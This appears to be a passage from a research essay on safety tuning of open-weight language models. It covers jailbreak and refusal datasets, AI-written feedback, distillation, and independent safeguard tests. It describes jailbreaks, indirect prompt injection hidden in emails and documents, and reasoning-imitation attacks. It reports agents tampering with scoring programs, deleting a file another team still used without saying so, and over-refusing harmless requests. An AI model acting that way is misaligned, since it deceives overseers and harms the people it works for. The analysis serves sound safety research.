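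Even so, many developers have not made full use of the attacks that are already public. In 2026, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models against known types of jailbreak from published research and community reports. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% for the disguised versions. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the increase was about 21 percentage points. Eight models are too few to show whether size matters, and the AI judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Still, the developers could have prepared for these attacks without any users of their own.

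Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been more robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. WildJailbreak's harmless examples are meant to prevent that last behavior.

Some types of attack have also lasted a long time. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning appeared in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge, and ndurner chose one such entry as the favourite in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. In the 2026 contest they were the most successful type, at 4.3% of attempts. A dataset that covers this type may stay useful after the specific wording of its attacks stops working.

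I think separating the harmful request from its disguise best reconciles these results. People will keep asking for help with the same crimes, so a good list of requests lasts for years, while the disguises need regular replacement. *ReSI* (2026), published in October, follows this approach. It takes requests from WildJailbreak, by then more than two years old, and uses newer automated methods to turn them into attacks on the current version of a model. The successful attacks then guide the next round of safety training. An open developer can do this without users, although automated methods may miss ideas that a person would have.

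### Languages, agents and dangerous subjects

Much of the evidence concerns English. Young tested only English prompts, and cites earlier research that found classifiers consistently less accurate in other languages. Cohere's Aya red-teaming set is an important exception. People wrote its prompts in eight languages and marked each harm as recognisable anywhere or specific to one culture. A dataset translated from English would contain few of these culture-specific harms. However, people use open-weight models in many more languages than these eight.

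Long conversations and agents are also poorly covered. The tests by Young, Piet and colleagues, and Maple and colleagues all used single prompts, so they did not cover attackers who work towards a goal over several turns. An indirect prompt injection hides the attack in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. These attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the 2025 agent challenge, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

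WildJailbreak offers little help with hidden instructions, because a refusal is often the wrong response. An agent that finds one in an email should ignore it and finish the user's task. Teaching this requires records of the whole task, including the tools and documents involved. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier tests of agent security and found that none covered tool use, coding and computer control together. Their own software covers all three, but a developer has to supply most of the attacks.

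Public data is scarcest on the most dangerous subjects. The five public tests that Kaiyom and colleagues chose cover six kinds of risk, from fraud to harassment, but not chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on each of those subjects, but with private prompts. Maple and colleagues also withhold their prompts, which cover weapons of mass harm. They found that this category and violent crime had the largest increases in unsafe answers under attack.

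Training examples for refusal don't need to contain dangerous answers, so developers could share more of them than they do. Requests that border on ordinary chemistry or medicine are more difficult. Experts have to write and label them, and a detailed enough question can give away part of its answer.

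## Can feedback written by AI models replace human feedback?

A developer that has prompts but cannot afford annotators can ask other AI models to write the answers and judge them. In the few direct tests, this synthetic feedback taught models to avoid harmful answers at least as well as paid human judgement did, and it cost far less. Ai2's Olmo 3 models are the best public example, because they learned most of their safe behaviour from other models' answers and Ai2 has published the data. But synthetic feedback reproduces the weaknesses of the models that generate it, and some of these models are closed, with owners who restrict their use for this purpose.

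### Principles, scores and unequal pairs

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements of harm with a short list of written principles. Their method begins with a model trained only to be helpful:

1. The model answers a harmful request, usually by complying.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, for example one that asks whether the answer is dangerous or illegal.
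3. It rewrites the answer to remove the fault. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with other principles.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
5. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI judge estimates, again from a principle, how likely each is to be the better one.
6. These estimates become preference data for a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows.

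People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons of harmlessness.

UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, uses AI judgement to rate the general quality of answers. Four models from a pool respond to each prompt, and GPT-4 scores every response for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average score becomes the preferred one.

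Ai2 also uses a method that needs no judge. A strong model and a weak one answer the same prompt, and the developer assumes that the strong model's answer is better. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that preference tuning on weak data can produce strong gains. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues found that imitating more answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made their thinking model worse, but pairing those same answers with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, improved it.

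The choice of pair and student matters, though. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a small Qwen2 model on answers from five such pairs, and the model's average score on seven capability tests rose by only 0.55 points. The 32B and 0.6B pairing that Ai2 relies on raised it by 0.17 points, while a mixed preference set raised it by 3.18.

Some comparisons cost even less to produce. Lambert describes prompting a model twice, once with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, and preferring the answer that follows the instruction. A short program can check the result. Safety tuning still needs a judge or a trusted source of answers, because no program can check whether advice about an overdose is safe.

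### One question through Ai2's pipeline

Suppose the question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is among the chat prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning. It could pass through these steps:

1. Ai2 checks that the prompt does not overlap with its tests.
2. GPT-4.1 writes an answer, and Olmo learns to imitate it.
3. Four models from a pool of more than 20 answer the question again. Exactly two of them come from a list of weaker models.
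4. GPT-4.1 scores the four answers on UltraFeedback's criteria. Say the averages are 5.0 for a careful answer, 4.3 for the bare figure, 2.5 for a refusal and 2.0 for an answer with the wrong limit.
5. The careful answer becomes the preferred one and the wrong limit the rejected one. Ai2 drops the pair if their lengths differ by more than 100 tokens, or word fragments.
6. DPO, the direct training on comparisons, makes the careful answer more likely relative to the wrong one.
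7. In reinforcement learning, Olmo writes eight answers and Qwen3 32B gives each a score between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0.9 when the average is 0.6 gets an advantage of 0.3, and training makes it more likely.

In this example the refusal never enters the preference data, so the pair doesn't discourage over-refusal. Ai2's earlier recipe, Tülu 3, picked the rejected answer at random from the lower-scoring ones and would have chosen the refusal one time in three. Ai2 switched to using the worst answer as the rejected one because larger differences between the paired answers produced better models. Its first attempt to modernise the UltraFeedback method had failed, probably because all the newer models in the pool wrote good answers and the judge found little difference between them.

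None of the four criteria measures harm. If someone asked for a lethal dose, an accurate answer that complied could score well on all four, while a correct refusal would lose points for helpfulness and instruction-following. GPT-4.1 may still score the compliant answer lower because of its own safety training, but the developer's instructions don't require it to.

### The safety data in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

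In November 2024, Ai2 released Tülu 3, a recipe for tuning Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 took the safety prompts from WildJailbreak, CoCoNot and the training data for the WildGuard classifier. CoCoNot also covers requests that a model should decline or question for reasons other than safety, for instance because they are incomplete, have no knowable answer or treat the model as a person.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 carried the Tülu 3 approach over to its own fully open models, with a preference for permissively licensed data. Olmo 3 followed on 20 November 2025 and reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts:

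| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts in fine-tuning | 110,983 (11.8% of the total) | 86,224 (3.8%) | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Safety prompts for comparisons | 63,695 candidates (15.0%) | 11,881 (5.9%) | 26,671 (10.3%) |
| Main source of new answers | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Source of preferences | GPT-4o's scores | Qwen3 pairs | Qwen3 pairs and GPT-4.1's scores |

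*Tulu 3* (2024) shows the effect of the safety data most clearly. After fine-tuning, its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 out of 100 on six safety tests, while a version trained without the safety prompts averaged 74.7. No capability score differed by as much as two points between the two versions, so safety data of this kind improves safety with little loss of ability. The second version's safety score also suggests that a model learns some caution from ordinary examples, many of which GPT-4o or GPT-4 had answered.

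Including the WildChat conversations, the part of the mix closest to real use, made the model better at chat but not safer on these tests. Removing them raised the safety score slightly, to 95.2.

Ettinger and colleagues ran similar experiments for Olmo 3 but measured only capabilities. Adding safety data to a small test mix for the Instruct model cut its score on a coding test from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding it to the mix for Think, the version that reasons before answering, raised the average across all tests from 39.2 to 40.9. These results show that safety data can interfere with other skills when the mix is small, but they don't show how much it contributed to Olmo 3's safety.

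### How Olmo compares with similar models

Ai2 tested its own models and their competitors in the same way. In this table, "lookalikes" are harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks, and higher numbers are better. Only the last two models use a separate reasoning stage before answering; the others don't have one or had it switched off.

| Model | Average of six safety tests | Jailbreaks refused | Lookalikes answered | StrongReject |
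|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 87.6 | 69.1% | 98.0% | 88.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 21.2% | 99.3% | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 77.7 | 37.4% | 97.3% | 85.3 |
| IBM Granite 3.3 8B | 74.3 | 66.4% | 84.7% | 82.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 71.1 | 43.0% | 94.4% | 76.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 89.5 | 60.5% | 98.8% | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 85.8 | 40.2% | 98.7% | 90.2 |
| Google Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 17.4% | 99.5% | 84.6 |
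| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 83.6 | 71.7% | 92.3% | 90.5 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 88.5 | 99.6% | 5.7% | 90.7 |

A non-profit with a small public demo thus scored better on safety than Alibaba and Google, which have enormous numbers of users. Part of the lead comes from the choice of tests. The jailbreaks and lookalikes come from the same WildJailbreak project as the training prompts, and Ai2's WildGuard classifier graded most of the answers. StrongReject gives a fairer comparison, since it covers 37 jailbreak techniques and Ai2 kept it out of development. Olmo still leads the Instruct models on that test, but only by 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

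The average can also hide a serious fault. K2-V2, from the open project LLM360, has the second-highest average in the table even though it refuses 94% of the harmless lookalikes.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), an audit conducted outside Ai2, tested the 7B models on two other sets of harmful requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the pretrained model, 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think. On AILuminate, the shares were 35.4%, 9.8% and 15.3%. The recipe therefore works on requests and with a judge that Ai2 did not choose, though the audit took only one answer per prompt.

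Ai2's later releases have added little on this question. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) acknowledges that the team had not considered what its change in network design meant for safety. The five small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released on 30 November 2026, are base models, which are pretrained but not tuned on feedback.

### The preference stage gave back some of the gains

Fine-tuning Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 to imitate good answers made them safer, but training them on AI preferences then undid part of that gain. Tülu 3's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 in the preference stage. Latif and colleagues found that the same stage increased unsafe answers in both branches of Olmo 3. In the Instruct branch, the rate of unsafe answers on the AILuminate benchmark was 4.8% after fine-tuning and about twice that in the final model.

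In Ai2's own tests, the 32B Instruct model refused 83.5% of jailbreaks before the preference stage and 51.5% after it. Over the same stage, the share of harmless prompts it answered despite their resemblance to harmful ones rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. Much of the change was a general shift towards answering, which reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

The source of the preferred answers may explain the shift. Many came from Qwen3 32B with its reasoning switched off, and in that mode it refused only 25.7% of the test jailbreaks. If it refused the training jailbreaks at the same rate, about three in four of its preferred answers to them were not refusals, though a non-refusal can still be harmless. A more capable model is also not necessarily safer. In tests by Latif and colleagues with reasoning off, Qwen3's unsafe rate fell from 47.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 16.4% at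 4 billion, then rose to 18.3% at 8 billion.

A developer could avoid this without user feedback by using unequal pairs for mathematics and chat, and taking the preferred answers to harmful prompts from a model that refuses reliably.

Longer reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on Think. Extending it from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the 32B model's safety average from 68.8 to 83.6 and its jailbreak refusal rate from 25.6% to 71.7%, although the training data had no separate safety category. Some of the chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 mix, so the Qwen judge may have rewarded refusals of some of them. If so, the safety gain was accidental, and a developer could not count on repeating it.

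### When people and AI judges disagree

Ai2 did not train a matching model on human judgement, so its results do not show whether that would have worked better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one chat model on human preferences about harm and another on the preferences of an AI judge, then asked people to rate the replies. The raters found 88% of the replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

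This is good evidence that AI judgement can reduce harmful answers, but weaker evidence for safety tuning as a whole, because a model that avoids every awkward question would also get a high harmlessness rating.

The AI judge reached this result even though it often disagreed with people. It matched human preferences about 78% of the time for summaries but only about 70% of the time for harmlessness. On ordinary chat questions, the Chatbot Arena team found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of the cases where both picked a winner, while two people agreed with each other in 81%. Judging harm is harder for humans too. Even clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis often disagreed with each other, so some of the AI judge's apparent errors may reflect disagreement among people.

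A developer can also divide the work between human and AI judges. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected human and AI judgements of the same 10,000 comparisons and trained a model to predict which ones would benefit from a human judge. Reward models trained on the resulting mix scored 7% to 13% higher on a standard test than those trained on human or AI judgements alone. Prompts that raise a moderate safety concern, as the paracetamol question does, were among those that gained most from human judgement.

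The savings could be large. If people judged 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons at the Llama 2 price and an AI model judged the rest at a tenth of that price, the cost would fall from $60,000 to about $17,000. A small developer could spend the difference on clinicians for the hardest cases.

### Faults that pass from one model to another

AI judges consistently tend to favour longer answers, the answer they read first, and text that resembles their own. In a fifth of Ai2's GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, so Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens for chat. Developers can address the order bias by asking the judge twice with the answers swapped. Random human errors partly cancel out across annotators, but a single AI judge repeats the same error in every comparison, and developers cannot correct for errors they do not know about.

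Using the same judge for training and testing hides such errors. Latif and colleagues repaired the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with just 30 training prompts. At each step they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had Claude Opus 4.8 score the copies' answers, and moved the weights towards the copies that scored best. Unsafe output fell, but Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the final test. The researchers say it is an open question whether another judge would find the same improvement.

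Their scoring rule does offer a good answer to over-refusal. For a harmless request, the reward is

r = (h − 1) / 4

and for a harmful one it is

r = 0.75 · (5 − a) / 4 + 0.25 · (5 − t) / 4

Here h is the helpfulness of the answer, a the harm in the answer and t the harm in the visible reasoning, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that refuses a request for a poison but works out half the recipe in its reasoning (a = 1, t = 3) gets a reward of 0.875 instead of 1. Refusing the paracetamol question gives h = 1 and a reward of 0, so a model cannot do well under this rule by refusing everything. Ai2 also tries to prevent over-refusal, using contrasting harmless prompts, and *Tulu 3* reports that those in CoCoNot helped.

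Models can also learn the wording of refusals without learning to withhold harmful content. Earlier research cited by Latif and colleagues found that safety training may affect mainly the opening words of an answer. If every training example begins with the same apology, an attacker who gets the model past the first few words may have little trouble getting the rest of a harmful answer. Some developers now train models to recover partway through a bad answer. More varied examples should also help. CoCoNot supplies some, including incomplete requests, where the right reply is a question rather than an apology.

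Another problem is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. In other experiments, misaligned behaviour spread through similarly harmless-looking data, which would give a filter for dangerous content nothing to remove.

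The risk to open developers seems limited, because the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different pretrained models. Olmo's teachers came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, while Ai2 pretrained Olmo itself. Tülu 3 may have been more exposed, since it was tuned from Llama 3.1 and other Llama 3.1 models wrote some of its training answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It also notes that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI has not disclosed how that service works.

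Teacher models also pass on visible traits. Ai2 removed training examples in which the model identified itself as another company's product, and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Ai2 could filter these out because it knew what to look for.

The prompts are the hardest part to replace. A better AI judge cannot make up for kinds of requests that are missing from them. AI models can invent requests by writing as imaginary people, as Ai2 had them do for mathematics and coding, but the results tend to be repetitive. Ai2's safety prompts are more realistic because they draw on real conversations. However, Olmo 3 reused them with new answers a year after Tülu 3, so most of the attacks were old.

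### Lessons from users at second hand

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, lets open developers benefit indirectly from deployment-scale feedback. OpenAI trains its models partly on what ChatGPT's users do. If OpenAI learned from those users that people asking about doses sometimes hint at despair, GPT-4.1's answers may reflect that, and a developer who trains a model on those answers gets the benefit without seeing the logs. The developer's model may also learn the flattery that users rewarded.

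The benefit extends only to the subjects the developer asks about. OpenThinker3 7B, an open model, learned to reason from another model's worked solutions in mathematics, coding and science, but the training also removed much of the caution it started with. It began as Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which scores 73.4 on Ai2's safety average. OpenThinker3 scores 31.6 and refuses 0.3% of the jailbreaks.

The legal position is less settled than the technique. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's contain a similar ban. It is unclear whether a free research model from a non-profit counts as competing with ChatGPT. The terms are also a contract with the customer, so they may not bind someone who downloads a public dataset of GPT-4.1 answers. Companies may still avoid building commercial products on such data because of the legal risk.

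Human data can have similar problems. For Tülu 3, Ai2 rejected NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats from users who had never agreed to let them be used in training.

The dispute became more public in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks that used Claude as a reward model. Ai2 used GPT-4.1 for the same job. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers that month. Anthropic also warned that models copied in this way may lack the original's safeguards. OpenThinker3 shows that this can happen when a developer copies only skills, though Tülu 3 shows that developers can copy refusals too if they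 ask for them.

Open-weight models offer a way around these restrictions. The licences for DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3 both allow distillation, and Ai2 already relies on both models for much of Olmo 3. Newer closed judges are not always better, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 in Ai2's early experiments. Training an Instruct model only on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker Qwen model raised its average on nine capability tests from 51.9 to 57.6, and adding GPT-judged pairs raised it to 60.4. Open-weight feedback therefore provided about two-thirds of the gain in general ability.

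Closed models may still have an advantage as teachers for safety. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained from the 7B Think model as it stood after its first stage of training, which used safety answers from DeepSeek R1. At that point, its safety average was 65.8. Further fine-tuning on the Instruct data, which included many answers from OpenAI's models, raised the average to 89.5. Some of that gain came from no longer reasoning before answering. On the same tests, switching off reasoning improved Qwen3 8B by 10 points and Qwen3 32B by 13, while Olmo improved by 24. Better answers in the training data could account for much of the remaining gain, although the two training sets also differed in other ways.

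Ai2 could test this directly by having an open-weight model that refuses reliably, such as Olmo 3 Instruct, write the safety answers for the next Think model. Anyone could keep using that model even if OpenAI changed its terms. The answers would still derive partly from GPT-4.1 and, through it, from ChatGPT's users.

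## Do open-weight models have weaker safeguards than closed ones?

In independent tests from 2026, the best closed models resisted misuse better than the open-weight models. But the two groups overlap, and on one test two closed models from large companies did worse than every open-weight model. The size of the gap is also hard to attribute to safety tuning alone, because evaluators often compare bare weights with closed products that are still running classifiers.

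### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Weak safeguards matter more in a capable model because it can help an attacker more.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers four kinds of safety test:

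- For malicious cyber requests, CAISI wrote 30 single messages with a clearly stated harmful or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. It sent them plainly, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times.
- For exploit development, the model worked as an agent on 10 tasks. Each gave it a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could. GLM-5.2 never refused.
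- For biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models did.
- For agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the agent had to read. Public attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used automated red teaming to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

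These tests are small. All ten exploit tasks concerned the same piece of software, and a model that refused a quarter of all exploit tasks would still have a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. The biology graders scored answers for completeness and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer could score as high as correct, dangerous advice. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who gets past a refusal may not gain much.

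### Why SaferAI found no refusals

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested the same model and found weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

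This seems to contradict CAISI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The likely explanation is that the requests differed in how openly they stated a harmful purpose. If someone asks for a program to wipe the computers of a hospital that sacked them, the harmful purpose is in the message, and a model can learn to recognise it. If someone supplies a flawed program and asks for a working exploit without giving a reason, they could be a criminal or a security tester, and both might use the same code. CAISI's 30 requests were of the first kind and its exploit tasks were of the second. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to the second kind too, and the two evaluators agree on tasks of that kind.

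Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this explanation. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered open-weight models on technical hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer a program, but it complied after a few retries.

The biology results are harder to reconcile, because CAISI did see GLM-5.2 hold back on some sensitive questions. SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have looked more like ordinary laboratory work. The two evaluators may also have scored responses differently. CAISI's compliance rate includes only answers its graders scored as fully compliant, so a cautious, partial answer would lower that rate without being a refusal.

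A model that never refuses technical work may still be well tuned. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and a model that refused to discuss exploits would have been little use. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks such defensive benefits are overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

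Closed developers can avoid part of this dilemma by checking who is asking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. An open-weight developer has to choose one behaviour for everyone who downloads the model, so training it to refuse exploit work denies help to defenders as well as criminals.

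### Cheating, hijacking and jailbreaks across many models

Tests on one model cannot show whether open-weight models have weaker safeguards in general. In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes results for open-weight and closed models on the same private tests. One of the tests measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 simulated workplaces, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

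| Model | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

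The best open-weight model did better than the worst of the Gemini 4 models. All four open-weight models did better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but none came close to the leaders. Small differences in the table mean little because 25 scenarios leave wide margins of error, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

This test is useful for judging safety tuning because it contains no harmful requests. A classifier for questions about weapons or malware would find nothing to block, so the differences probably come mostly from training.

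The results for indirect prompt injection favour closed models more clearly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both open-weight, compared with 2.3% for the closed Gemini 4 Argon. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, a single attack would succeed about 17% of the time against Nemotron, 7% against Kimi and 0.2% against Gemini. Training may not explain all of this difference, since the company hosting a closed model can also filter out hidden instructions.

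Google therefore made both the model that cheated most and one of the hardest to hijack. A developer can be strong on one kind of safety and weak on another, and a single ranking of open against closed models would hide this.

Gray Swan's tests on chemical and biological weapons show that even the leading closed models give way sometimes. It tries jailbreaks made up of one message or several, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

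| Closed model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 13% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a 44% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Other closed models are weaker still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

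In Gray Swan's November contest, the Hazard Hunt, attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Those were the weakest and strongest models, so the 38-fold difference exaggerates the typical gap. The average success rate across all models was 2.8%.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more tests with NVIDIA, but it says it pays for its public evaluations itself. NVIDIA scored poorly, so there is no sign that the partnership raised its scores.

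An older comparison, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested five models that handle text and images. The only open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, placed in the middle. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer models. The rules column covers requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act.

| Model | Standard text tests | Text jailbreaks | Following official rules | Attacks using images |
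|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| ByteDance Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 68.3 |

Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, ranked second for following official rules and for resisting image-based attacks, but fourth for resisting text jailbreaks. On the standard tests, GPT-5.2 and Grok, both closed, differed by 25 points, more than twice the difference between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL. A model's developer seems to matter at least as much as whether its weights are public, although one open-weight model cannot represent the rest.

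Ma and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL follows explicit rules well but performs poorly when the meaning of a request is disguised. GLM-5.2 has a similar weakness with exploit work, where the request contains no harmful purpose for the model to detect.

### Comparing bare weights with a complete product

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* notes that model-level safeguards include pretraining data filtering as well as safety tuning. Several prominent comparisons test open-weight models with only model-level safeguards, but test closed models with system-level safeguards too.

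CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, without adding any system-level safeguards. It tested the closed models as the public receives them, including any classifiers their developers had switched on. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's own service might have given different results. That service can have protections that a private copy lacks.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, made the same choice for the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own test of whether refusals survive common attack techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias and manipulation.

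The index rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. Suppose refusals counted for two-thirds of the score, a weight chosen here only for illustration. A model that refused everything would score

(2/3) × 100 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 67

while one that refused 85% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 88. The formula limits the reward for over-refusal, but a cautious model can still beat a more helpful one. With the same weights, refusing 98% and answering 75% would score about 90.

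Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without classifiers. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker could obtain, and the comparison is fair for that purpose because an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to add a classifier. But the overall ranking cannot show whose safety tuning is better. The separate Open Weights Safety Index is more informative about tuning because every model in it runs without classifiers.

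Suppose an open-weight model and a closed one have both learned to refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the closed model's provider adds a classifier that blocks 10 of the other 20. An evaluator would record 20 harmful answers from the open-weight model and 10 from the closed one, even though the two models are equally well trained.

CAISI's capability tests hint that something similar happens with exploit development. CAISI tested versions of the closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled but their trained refusals intact. On ExploitBench, the source of the ten tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused, a model earns points for each stage of control that its exploit achieves. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Since trained refusals did not stop the closed models from doing this kind of work, much of the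 protection that their users encounter probably comes from the surrounding system.

CAISI did not repeat its safeguard tests on these versions. Repeating them would be one of the most direct ways to find out whether closed developers tune their models better, but few outside bodies have the necessary access.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, tried to isolate the model in another way, by leaving out of its score any prompt that a provider blocked before it reached the model. The study covers several areas, including refusals, prompt injection, the protection of secrets and faithfulness to sources. On standard tests such as StrongReject, Ubicloud found that open models matched the closed ones it used as a baseline.

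This result suggests that trained refusals of familiar harmful requests may differ little between the two groups. But leaving out blocked prompts can make closed models look worse than they are. Suppose a provider blocks the 40 most blatant of 100 harmful requests, and its model refuses 48 of the other 60. The model scores 80%. If it had received all 100, it would probably have refused the 40 blatant ones too and scored 88%. An open-weight model that received all 100 and refused 85 would appear safer, even though the closed model would probably have refused more of the same requests. Developers have also had the most opportunity to prepare for standard tests. In addition, a company that rents out computers may benefit if customers run open models.

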